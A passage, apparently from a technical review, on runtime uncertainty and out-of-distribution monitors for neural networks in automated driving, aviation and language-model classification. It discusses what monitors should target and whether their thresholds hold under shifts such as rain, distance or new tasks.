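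Feature distance has a similar problem, because nothing in training makes a network learn features that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. In larger tests, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor could not do because it wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets. Much of the overlap was therefore in the features themselves, and a better distance formula could not have removed it.

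### Wrong predictions

By 2022, many researchers were testing new monitors mainly on unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues, the same four researchers who proposed safety gain and availability cost, argued that this was a substitute for the real goal, which is to stop wrong predictions from reaching the rest of the system. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

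D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others, which they call out-of-model-scope. Two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes and so need different monitors. Guérin and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes need a substitute when the real goal is hard to measure. Here it is easy to measure, since anyone with a labelled test set can check which predictions are wrong.

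They then asked how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They knew which test images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate the detector's decisions without building it. They combined each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained images altered by brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial images, which are changed slightly to fool the network. They used two networks for each combination, which gave 54 tests.

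In the 18 tests with new classes, the perfect detector raised no false alarms, because a network cannot correctly classify an image from a class it wasn't trained on. But in at least half of these tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

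The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network gets 630 of 10,000 familiar images wrong, as the CIFAR-10 network did, and the test adds 10,000 images of new classes. The perfect detector then misses 630 of 10,630 errors, or 6%. If the test adds only 500 such images, the detector misses 630 of 1,130 errors, or 56%. A car that rarely meets anything new would be closer to the second case.

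Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 tests, and the ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on catching errors or unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box, the box monitor described earlier, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much at catching unfamiliar inputs. A researcher who chose a monitor by its results on unfamiliar inputs could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

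The choice of target also affects how engineers should build a monitor. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. A monitor meant to catch unfamiliar inputs should treat those images as normal, but one meant to catch errors should flag them. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified training images out while fitting Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%. Precision rounded to 68% in both cases, though a statistical test showed a slight loss.

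*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a later paper by three of the 2022 study's four authors, also tests whether monitors catch the network's errors. It uses unforeseen threats, with no examples of them available for choosing the threshold. Hashemi and colleagues also tested their combined monitor on errors, though they still call the detection of unfamiliar inputs a "valuable proxy". They excluded unfamiliar images that the network classified correctly and added familiar ones that it got wrong. With thresholds set for false alarms on 10% of correct predictions, the combined monitor caught 22% of the errors on familiar CIFAR-10 images and 50% of those on familiar traffic signs. An earlier Gaussian monitor, designed for unfamiliar inputs, caught 11% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 10% that random alarms would have caught.

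Errors can also be hard to define. Ferreira and colleagues note that a network predicting a steering angle is always off by some amount, so someone has to decide how large a deviation counts as an error. Asking the monitor to catch errors also gives them all equal weight, even though mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what the car does.

### Wrong predictions that create a hazard

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation focuses on harm, requiring manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform in real use, as UN News (2026) reported. The draft regulation centred on a safety case,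 a structured argument backed by evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that this argument must show that the manufacturer has identified and mitigated the hazards.

The best experimental case for targeting hazards comes from an off-road robot. Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, observe that "novelty and hazard do not coincide", because unfamiliar ground may be safe and familiar ground may become dangerous. A person had taken control before each accident, so the recordings contained no accidents to learn from. Three people therefore watched the recordings and marked the first frame where continuing on the chosen path would lead into danger. Kang and Seo used the median of the three times as the label.

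Their alarm looks four seconds ahead in eight half-second steps. For each step b, it estimates the probability p_b that danger will begin then, given that it has not begun earlier. It combines these into a single score:

s = 1 − Π_b (1 − p_b)

The alarm then adds up evidence over time. If z_t is how far the score in frame t lies above its usual level, in robust standard deviations, the running total is

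C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − 3)

A frame with z_t = 5 adds 2 to the total, while an ordinary frame with z_t = 0 subtracts 3, so ordinary frames soon cancel the effect of a single odd one. The robot raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold chosen from normal driving at the same site.

Kang and Seo tested the alarm on 142 hazardous events at five new sites, with a target of ten false alarms an hour. It caught 85. The best of nine other methods caught 26, even though Kang and Seo let these methods accumulate evidence the same way where it helped. A method that measured how far the terrain's features were from normal caught 24. Twenty of those were at one site, where bushes and tree trunks visibly blocked the path. At the other four sites, it caught 4 of 92 events, while Kang and Seo's alarm caught 45.

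Kang and Seo made the most relevant comparison for the choice of target. They trained the same model with only the labels changed, and it caught 85 events when trained on the moment danger began but 34 when trained on the moment the person took control.

The hazards in this study came from the terrain ahead, not from a network's wrong answers, so the study doesn't test a confidence monitor directly. The result also depended heavily on how much weight each label received in training, and with equal weights the alarm caught only 45 events. A hazard target also doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs. At the three sites where a person drove the robot, the alarm never caught more than about 60% of events, however many false alarms Kang and Seo allowed. They suggest that the missed events may be kinds of hazard that were rare in the training data.

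### A driving monitor tested on errors and on hazards

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (May 2025) tested one monitor against both errors and hazards. The monitor predicts whether a camera-based detector will miss an object, using the driving conditions rather than the detector's confidence. It describes each image by weather, road type and time of day, plus five image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur.

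The monitor learns from images one at a time. It first predicts whether the detector missed something, then receives the answer and updates itself. It groups similar conditions into clouds, each with an average, or prototype, p_k. How strongly new conditions o belong to cloud k depends on their distance from the prototype:

μ_k(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p_k‖² / σ_k²)

Membership in a cloud is 1 at its prototype and 0.5 at a distance of σ_k. Each cloud has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, then expect this result", where the result is a weighted sum of the conditions. These rules are called fuzzy because membership is a matter of degree. If an image fits no existing cloud, the monitor starts a new one. It can also merge or remove clouds.

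After training on 6,127 images, the monitor had ten clouds. Two predicted missed objects, one for very dark images of city streets on clear nights and one for certain city streets on overcast days. An engineer can read these rules, look at an example image for each, and exclude the conditions from the car's operating domain. The study excluded them and then tested the monitor on about 2,300 new images from the remaining conditions. It compared the fuzzy rules with several other classifiers trained on the same data, including a neural network.

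| What counts as an error | Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any missed object | Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |
| Any missed object | Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Missed car directly ahead | Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |
| Missed car directly ahead | Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |

Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor in a given test. Here the totals differ (0.41 and 0.47 in the test with any missed object), so the residual hazards are not strictly comparable. A rough calculation within each row suggests that the fuzzy rules caught about 4% of the errors in this test and rejected 2.5% of the good images. The neural network caught 7% and rejected 9%, which is worse than rejecting images at random. A monitor that raised alarms at random had the highest safety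 gain, 0.20, but its availability cost was 0.24.

The hazard test counted only missed cars in the region directly ahead, and the study assumed that every such miss would end in a crash. The fuzzy monitor raised alarms on about 3.2% of images in both tests, so these were probably the same alarms. About 55% of them were right when any missed object counted, but none were when only hazards counted. The neural network caught about 85% of the hazards but rejected 77% of the safe images and raised 160 false alarms for each hazard it caught.

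The study concludes that the fuzzy monitor can improve safety without making the detector much less available, but the hazard test supports only the claim about availability. The study attributes the lack of safety gain to the restricted operating domain, which left little to improve. There were indeed only about 11 hazardous images, and a monitor that catches none of 11 could still have a true catch rate of up to 24%. Another likely reason is that weather and brightness describe the whole image, so they can suggest that the detector will miss something, but not whether the missed object is a car in the next lane or one directly ahead.

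### Three kinds of monitor on a landing aircraft

An engineer can use monitors with different targets together. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues divided monitors into three kinds and ran all three together on runway detection. Operating-domain monitors check whether the system is being used as intended. Unfamiliar-input monitors compare the input with the training data, without using the network. Model-error monitors use the network's internal values or outputs. By this classification, the largest softmax output, energy and Mahalanobis distance are all model-error monitors, even though researchers proposed some of them for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

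Terms still vary between studies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes monitoring of a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) focuses on the internal representation and calls an input "out-of-model-scope" if the network does not activate the features it normally relies on. Guérin and colleagues use the same term when the network's prediction is wrong.

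In the study by Dario and colleagues, the operating-domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach. Even specifying the data for this domain was difficult, since only 64% of the images in the original training set met those limits. Dario and colleagues trained the detector on that 64%. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The model-error monitor was a box monitor built from correct detections. The table shows the results on 2,212 test images, of which the detector got about 20% wrong. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

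| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 3.5 |
| Unfamiliar input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 3.7 |
| Model error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 1.7 |
| Operating domain and model error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 2.7 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 3.2 |

Each monitor caught about a fifth of the errors, and together they caught nearly half, so they were mostly catching different ones. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other. The false alarms weaken that conclusion, because any monitor that rejects enough images will catch some errors that the others miss. Rejecting images at random would produce about 4.0 false alarms per error caught, and the operating-domain and unfamiliar-input monitors did only slightly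 better. Adding the unfamiliar-input monitor to the other two produced 4.7 false alarms for each additional error caught, the same as rejecting the remaining images at random.

The unfamiliar-input monitor was far more useful on damaged images. Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise or excessive brightness to the test images at three strengths. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The model-error monitor caught only 6% of those errors, perhaps because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relied on. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image, which is reasonable when so many predictions are wrong.

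In the heaviest fog, the detector was right on 71% of images. The unfamiliar-input monitor caught 96% of the detector's errors but also rejected 94% of the images the detector got right. Dario and colleagues count these rejections as false alarms because they score all three monitors on the detector's errors. However, their definition of the operating domain requires clear daylight and excludes fog. Under that definition, the monitor was right to reject the foggy images, whether or not the detector had found the runway. The operating-domain monitor could not reject them for fog because the dataset contained no weather information. A fairer test would score this kind of rejection against the operating limits and use the detector's errors only for images within them.

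## Whether a threshold chosen in one situation holds in another

Engineers choose a threshold on recorded data and then use it on roads where the weather, light and traffic may differ. Guarantees from methods such as Learn then Test cover only new data that resemble the data used to choose the threshold, so a manufacturer who has shown that a threshold works in clear weather still has to find out whether it works in rain. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to evaluate how a vehicle responds to triggering conditions, meaning specific conditions that can lead to hazardous behaviour. But as Patel and Jung point out, the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not cover others.

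### Four changes that can break a threshold

In the clear-weather example, a threshold of 1.95 keeps the share of errors among accepted predictions to 1%. Patel and Jung describe four changes that can push this share above the limit even if the threshold stays the same: more overlap between uncertainty values, more wrong predictions, a shift in the uncertainty values, and errors spread differently over the frames. The table shows the effects of the first three in this example.

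| Change | AUROC | Errors among accepted predictions at 1.95 | False alarms with a new threshold that meets the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| More overlap (mean of wrong predictions falls from 2 to 1.2) | 0.80 | 1.6% | 16% |
| More wrong predictions (400 instead of 200) | 0.92 | 2.0% | 11% |
| Shifted values (both means fall by 0.8) | 0.92 | 1.6% | 2.6% |

A lower threshold fully corrects the shift. After either of the other two changes, a new threshold can meet the limit again only if the monitor rejects many more correct predictions.

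Of these three changes, only greater overlap lowers AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are or on a shift that moves all uncertainty values equally.

How errors are spread over frames matters when the limit applies to the average share of errors per frame. Suppose a detector's monitor accepts 100 detections in ten frames, with 11 in each of nine frames and one in the tenth, and one of the 100 is wrong. If the error is in a frame with 11 detections, the average share per frame is 0.9%. If it is the only detection in its frame, the average is 10%. AUROC doesn't depend on how detections are grouped into frames, so it can be the same in both cases.

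Rank correlation, another common test of uncertainty measures, also stays the same when every uncertainty value rises by the same amount. In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) attached a Monte Carlo dropout monitor to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. For a network trained on daytime images, the correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.68 by day and 0.77 at night. For a network trained on clear-weather images, the correlation was 0.74 in clear weather, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. The monitor was meant to warn the driver or slow the car when uncertainty passed a preset threshold, but Vogt and colleagues did not test whether a threshold chosen by day would work at night. The correlations can't show whether it would, because the night-time figure would be the same even if darkness had raised every uncertainty value equally.

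### A direct test with LiDAR detectors

In October 2026, Patel and Jung tested directly whether thresholds transfer. They trained four PointPillars networks, which find objects in LiDAR data, on each of two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. A detection counted only if at least three of the four networks found the car.

One uncertainty measure, the spatial measure, is 1 minus the average overlap between the networks' boxes. The other, the existence measure, is 1 minus the networks' average confidence, where a network that found nothing counts as zero. If three networks have confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 and the fourth misses the car, the existence measure is 0.35.

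Patel and Jung tested limits on the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones in each frame, averaged over frames. They set targets of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. They chose a threshold in one situation with Learn then Test, applied it unchanged in another, and computed a 95% confidence interval for the average share of errors there. They called the limit applicable if the whole interval met it, not applicable if the whole interval exceeded it, and not determined otherwise. In some situations, no threshold passed the selection step.

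Patel and Jung transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far detections on each dataset, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two datasets. Switching datasets also changed the sensor, the location and the trained detector, so they used that transfer as a control. They repeated everything with five random divisions of the frames.

At the 1% limit, only the transfer of the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions. One transfer from near to far on KITTI failed in one division, and one from far to near on nuScenes failed in three. No transfer between clear weather and rain failed. No threshold passed selection at the 0.1% or 0.01% limit.

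At the 10% limit, thresholds for at least one measure failed in at least four of the five divisions when transferred to far distance and to rain. They always passed when transferred in the opposite directions. The table shows one measure for each kind of transfer that failed when the new situation had more wrong detections.

| Transfer | Measure | AUROC | Wrong detections, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
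| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

AUROC fell only as distance increased. It rose sharply from the other dataset to KITTI, but uncertainty values were lower on KITTI, so the old threshold accepted more wrong detections there.

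In rain, a larger share of accepted detections were wrong, but this increase would not have been visible in AUROC. The threshold accepted nearly the same fractions of correct and wrong detections as in clear weather, and median uncertainty values moved by at most 0.03, which rules out greater overlap and shifted values as the main causes. Wrong detections had become more common, which alone would raise the share of errors among all accepted detections from 12% to about 17%, matching what Patel and Jung measured. The average share of errors per frame rose more, from 9% to 17%, because relatively more of the errors were in frames with few accepted detections.

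These results don't prove that rain caused the failure, because they rest on 24 rainy recordings that also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. The nuScenes detector was also weak, finding only 40% of the labelled cars after about half the usual training.

The thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a transfer accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Most of this loss comes from the strict limit, since even thresholds chosen and used in the same situation accepted a median of at most 33%. One threshold transferred from KITTI to nuScenes accepted almost nothing. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors, so a monitor that rejects everything meets any limit. But when the monitor rejects a correct detection of a car, the vehicle's motion planner never receives that detection. Patel and Jung therefore want engineers to report the share of correct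 detections accepted whenever a threshold meets the limit, and to set a second target for missed objects.

### Counting recordings instead of frames

Those results come from treating every frame as an independent example, but consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position. Patel and Jung so repeated the analysis with each recording as one example. The number of transfer tests with a definite result fell from 168 to 5 out of 240. All 5 were passes on nuScenes at the 10% limit.

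The datasets were too small to choose and test a threshold for a 1% limit. The zero-failure bound requires at least 299 error-free recordings to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it. The test needs more because it allows only a 2.5% chance of a wrong pass. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, and each part of the analysis had 9 to 12 rainy ones. Even if ten rainy test recordings contained no accepted errors, they could show only that the average share of errors is below about 31%.

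Both the evidence that thresholds fail after a transfer and the evidence that they hold are therefore weaker than the frame counts suggest. The failures probably do not come from near-identical frames in the selection and test data. When Patel and Jung kept each recording entirely in one part of the data but still counted frames, every transfer that had failed in at least four of the five divisions again failed in at least four.

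Before sending out a test car, a manufacturer can calculate the minimum number of recordings it needs. A 1% limit in rain requires at least 667 independent drives or scenes, and more if any of them contains an accepted error. Clips cut from one rainy afternoon would not be independent, because they would share the same car, day and weather.

### Thresholds for threats that nobody has seen

Engineers can test a threshold in conditions they expect, such as rain. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) examined how to choose a threshold when the future threat is unknown. It tested 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image datasets, two networks per dataset and four uncertainty measures (largest softmax output, energy, Mahalanobis distance and a box monitor). It tested each one on nine threats, including images of new classes, blurred or brightened images, and images altered to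 fool the network.

For each threat, the study chose thresholds on four sets of selection data:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat in question
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

It then tested each threshold on separate familiar images and separate examples of the threat in question.

The F1 rule performed badly at first, choosing a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 runs. The cause was the mix of examples in the selection data. If 80% of them are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 score of 0.89, which a weak uncertainty measure may not beat. The study therefore repeated examples from the smaller group to bring the two groups closer in size, and also tried the geometric mean. The rebalanced F1 rule caught more errors than the geometric mean but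 raised more false alarms.

Thresholds worked best when the selection data contained familiar images and the threat in question. When the data also included the eight unrelated threats, thresholds did no better than when the relevant threat was left out, because its examples were too small a part of the mixture.

When the data used to choose the threshold didn't include the threat being tested, adding other threats to that data helped under the rebalanced F1 rule but hurt under the geometric mean. For engineers who don't know what threats to expect, the study recommends choosing the threshold with the geometric mean, using only familiar images.

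One case suggests why including unrelated threats can make a threshold worse. Some altered images had high uncertainty values although the network still classified them correctly, while some barely visible attacks caused errors with low values. Mixing them widened the distributions of values for both correct and incorrect predictions. The F1 rule then set the threshold too low because it favored catching the errors with low values, and the geometric mean set it too high because it favored not flagging the correct predictions with high values.

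The study also tested the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions in the selection data. Compared with the geometric mean, this rule raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer errors and had lower balanced scores. Because the rule is meant to limit false alarms, these results are a reason to reject it only if missed errors and false alarms matter about equally.

These findings have limited practical use because, as the study notes, an engineer who already had examples of a threat would normally train the network on them. The study compares average ranks, so it does not show how much performance a monitor loses when the threat is unknown, or whether any fixed error limit still holds.

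### The same ranking can produce different failures

Language models provide a clearer example of two measures that rank errors equally well but differ in how well their thresholds transfer. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose from a fixed list of options, for instance to sort customer requests. They trained two models of different sizes three times each and tested each version on nine changed sets of questions, for a total of 27 tests per model. Some sets had new subjects or different proportions of each answer, and others had reordered or reworded options. The limit in each test was 10% errors among accepted answers.

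With the largest probability as the confidence measure, the smaller model exceeded the limit in 15 of the 27 tests. With a learned score and a threshold chosen the same way, it exceeded the limit in only 5. The larger model exceeded it in 5 tests with the largest probability and 3 with the learned score. Yet the two measures ranked the smaller model's errors almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.76.

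Saeed and colleagues suggest that a threshold on the largest probability does not carry over when the number of options changes. A probability of 0.6 means something different with two options than with 77. The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones. Part of its advantage may come from accepting fewer of the smaller model's answers, 38% compared with 43% for the threshold.

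Counting violations can also make an overly strict monitor look better than it is. At a 5% limit, no threshold passed certification for several of the monitors on the smaller model, so they rejected every answer and had no violations.

### Reweighting and fresh labels

If the proportions of different kinds of input have changed but the inputs of each kind have not, engineers can reweight the selection data to match the new proportions and choose a threshold that suits them. Suppose requests that a virtual assistant can't handle make up 6.25% of the selection data but 30% of real traffic. Each of these requests then gets a weight of 4.8, and each ordinary request gets a weight of about 0.75.

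Priye and colleagues tested this remedy with a limit of 10% errors among accepted answers. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the error rate under the old thresholds reached 25%. Reweighting with the exact proportions lowered it to 6.5%, but the monitor accepted only 46% of requests. In practice, engineers have to estimate the proportions. With estimated weights, the monitor accepted 69% of requests, but 13% of the accepted answers were wrong, which is above the limit.

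The system also has to detect that the mix has changed, and confidence values may not show it. In tests by Saeed and colleagues, detectors based on confidence or on distance from familiar inputs caught a change in the proportions of answers in at most 1% of cases, because each question still resembled familiar ones. Comparing the proportions of the model's predicted answers with their usual values detected the change in 95% to 99% of cases, after about 36 questions. This comparison also raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams, above its 5% target.

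Reweighting cannot help if the inputs look the same but the network gets more of them wrong. For example, a company might reassign some requests to another department, making the old answer to a familiar question wrong. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. At a severity of 5%, new labels brought the error rate down to 8.7%, but only by roughly halving the share of requests accepted. At 10%, no threshold passed certification. Regular checks on a labelled sample were too slow to prevent harm. Within 2,000 probes, they detected a milder 2.5% change only 11% of the time.

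A small set of new labels may not be enough either. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on three new tasks and chose a threshold for each with 160 labelled questions. This worked well on requests to a virtual assistant, where the smaller model answered 45% with an error rate of 4.5% and the larger model answered 67% with an error rate of 3.5%. Neither model answered any of the banking requests. On financial tweets, the smaller model answered about 5 of 400, and 2 of those answers were wrong.

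### Thresholds that adapt without labels

A monitor could also adjust itself during operation, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested this for detectors of unfamiliar inputs in 96 combinations of data and networks, covering images, text and documents.

A fixed threshold chosen on the training data for a 10% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 19.4% on new inputs of a familiar kind, which is a good reason to adjust thresholds. The features of the new inputs varied more than those of the training data. A threshold chosen on held-out examples of the new inputs gave exactly 10%. Part of the remedy is therefore to choose the threshold on data kept separate from the training data, but this works only while new inputs resemble the data used to choose it.

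Some adaptive detectors keep a collection of inputs that they have judged unfamiliar, and treat anything similar as unfamiliar too. They add a fixed share of each batch to this collection, even if the batch contains only familiar inputs. Each mistake makes similar familiar inputs look more unfamiliar, which leads to further mistakes. Balachandran measured how the chance q that the next addition is a mistake depends on the share ρ of mistakes already in the collection:

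q(ρ) = a + bρ

The collection settles where q(ρ) = ρ, which gives ρ = a / (1 − b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.945, which are close to the measured values, ρ is 0.91. A detector that initially gets 5% of its additions wrong can therefore end up with a collection that is 91% wrong.

The effect was worst when unfamiliar inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, as they often do in practice. When they made up at most 10% of such a stream, adaptation lowered the detectors' AUROC by an average of 0.163. A repeat with new random seeds gave a smaller loss, 0.114.

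Balachandran prevented this feedback by judging each addition against a fixed set of familiar examples rather than against the collection itself. In the main tests, mistakes made up at most about 11% of the collection. The safeguard kept the adaptive part from doing harm, but the adaptive part did not improve detection.

A different method adjusts only the threshold. Suppose that at most 5% of the inputs are unfamiliar and the false-alarm limit is 10%. The monitor can reject the 9.5% of inputs with the highest uncertainty values. Even if all of those are familiar, they make up at most 10% of the familiar inputs, so the limit holds. Balachandran's method estimates the share of unfamiliar inputs from the stream and adds a margin for sampling error. It met the limit in all 1,695 tests where the old threshold had drifted substantially, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.2%. Its median detection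 rate was 67% of what a threshold chosen with labels achieved.

Without labels, no method can always stay within a false-alarm limit and still catch every unfamiliar input. When high uncertainty values become more common in the stream, familiar inputs may have changed or unfamiliar inputs with similar values may have arrived, and the unlabelled values can be identical in both cases. A monitor with a 10% false-alarm limit can reject at most 10% of the stream, because all of it might be familiar. If 5% of the stream is unfamiliar and has values like the highest tenth of the familiar ones, the two groups make up 5% + 9.5% = 14.5% of the stream. The monitor can then catch at most 10 / 14.5, or 69%, of the unfamiliar inputs.

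In rain, a network's uncertainty values may rise because raindrops have affected correct predictions, in which case the confidence monitor's threshold should rise too. They may also rise because the network is making more errors, in which case a higher threshold would cause the monitor to miss more of them.

### One strict threshold for every situation

Engineers can avoid having to recognise the situation by choosing one threshold that meets the limit in every situation they have tested. A threshold that meets the limit in both clear weather and rain also meets it however often it rains. One that meets the limit only on average can exceed it when rain becomes more common. Suppose errors make up 0.5% of accepted predictions per frame in clear weather and 3% in rain. If 10% of frames are rainy, the overall average is 0.75%, which is within a 1% limit, but if 30% are rainy, it is 1.25%. This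 reasoning does not apply to distance, because one frame can contain both near and far objects.

Patel and Jung tried using the same thresholds for near and far detections. None failed the test in either situation, although some results were undetermined. However, the monitor accepted fewer correct near detections with a shared threshold than with one chosen for near detections alone.

If rain raises all uncertainty values in the clear-weather example by 0.8, a separate threshold of 2.75 for rain limits errors to 1% of accepted predictions and rejects 2.6% of correct predictions. A common threshold of 1.95 for both conditions also meets the 1% limit in rain, but it rejects 12.5% of correct predictions there.

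The cautious threshold depends on whether the engineer wants to limit false alarms or missed errors. To keep false alarms to 5% or less in both rain and clear weather, the engineer has to use the higher threshold, the one for rain, and accept more missed errors in clear weather.

In the language-model tests, Saeed and colleagues compared a threshold chosen on the original tasks with one chosen on two different tasks. Applying the stricter of the two to every question gave the fewest violations of the 10% limit, 3 of 27 for the smaller model and 2 of 27 for the larger. With their own score, the monitor accepted 53% of the larger model's answers under this rule, and 60% when it used the stricter threshold only for questions it did not recognise. They found this rule after looking at the results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

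It was less reliable to use the stricter threshold only after an alarm. On a set of exam questions, the share of streams that exceeded the limit fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model but only from 100% to 84% for the larger. On banking requests and financial tweets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% in which it was most confident. A stricter threshold could meet the limit on these two tasks only by rejecting almost every answer.
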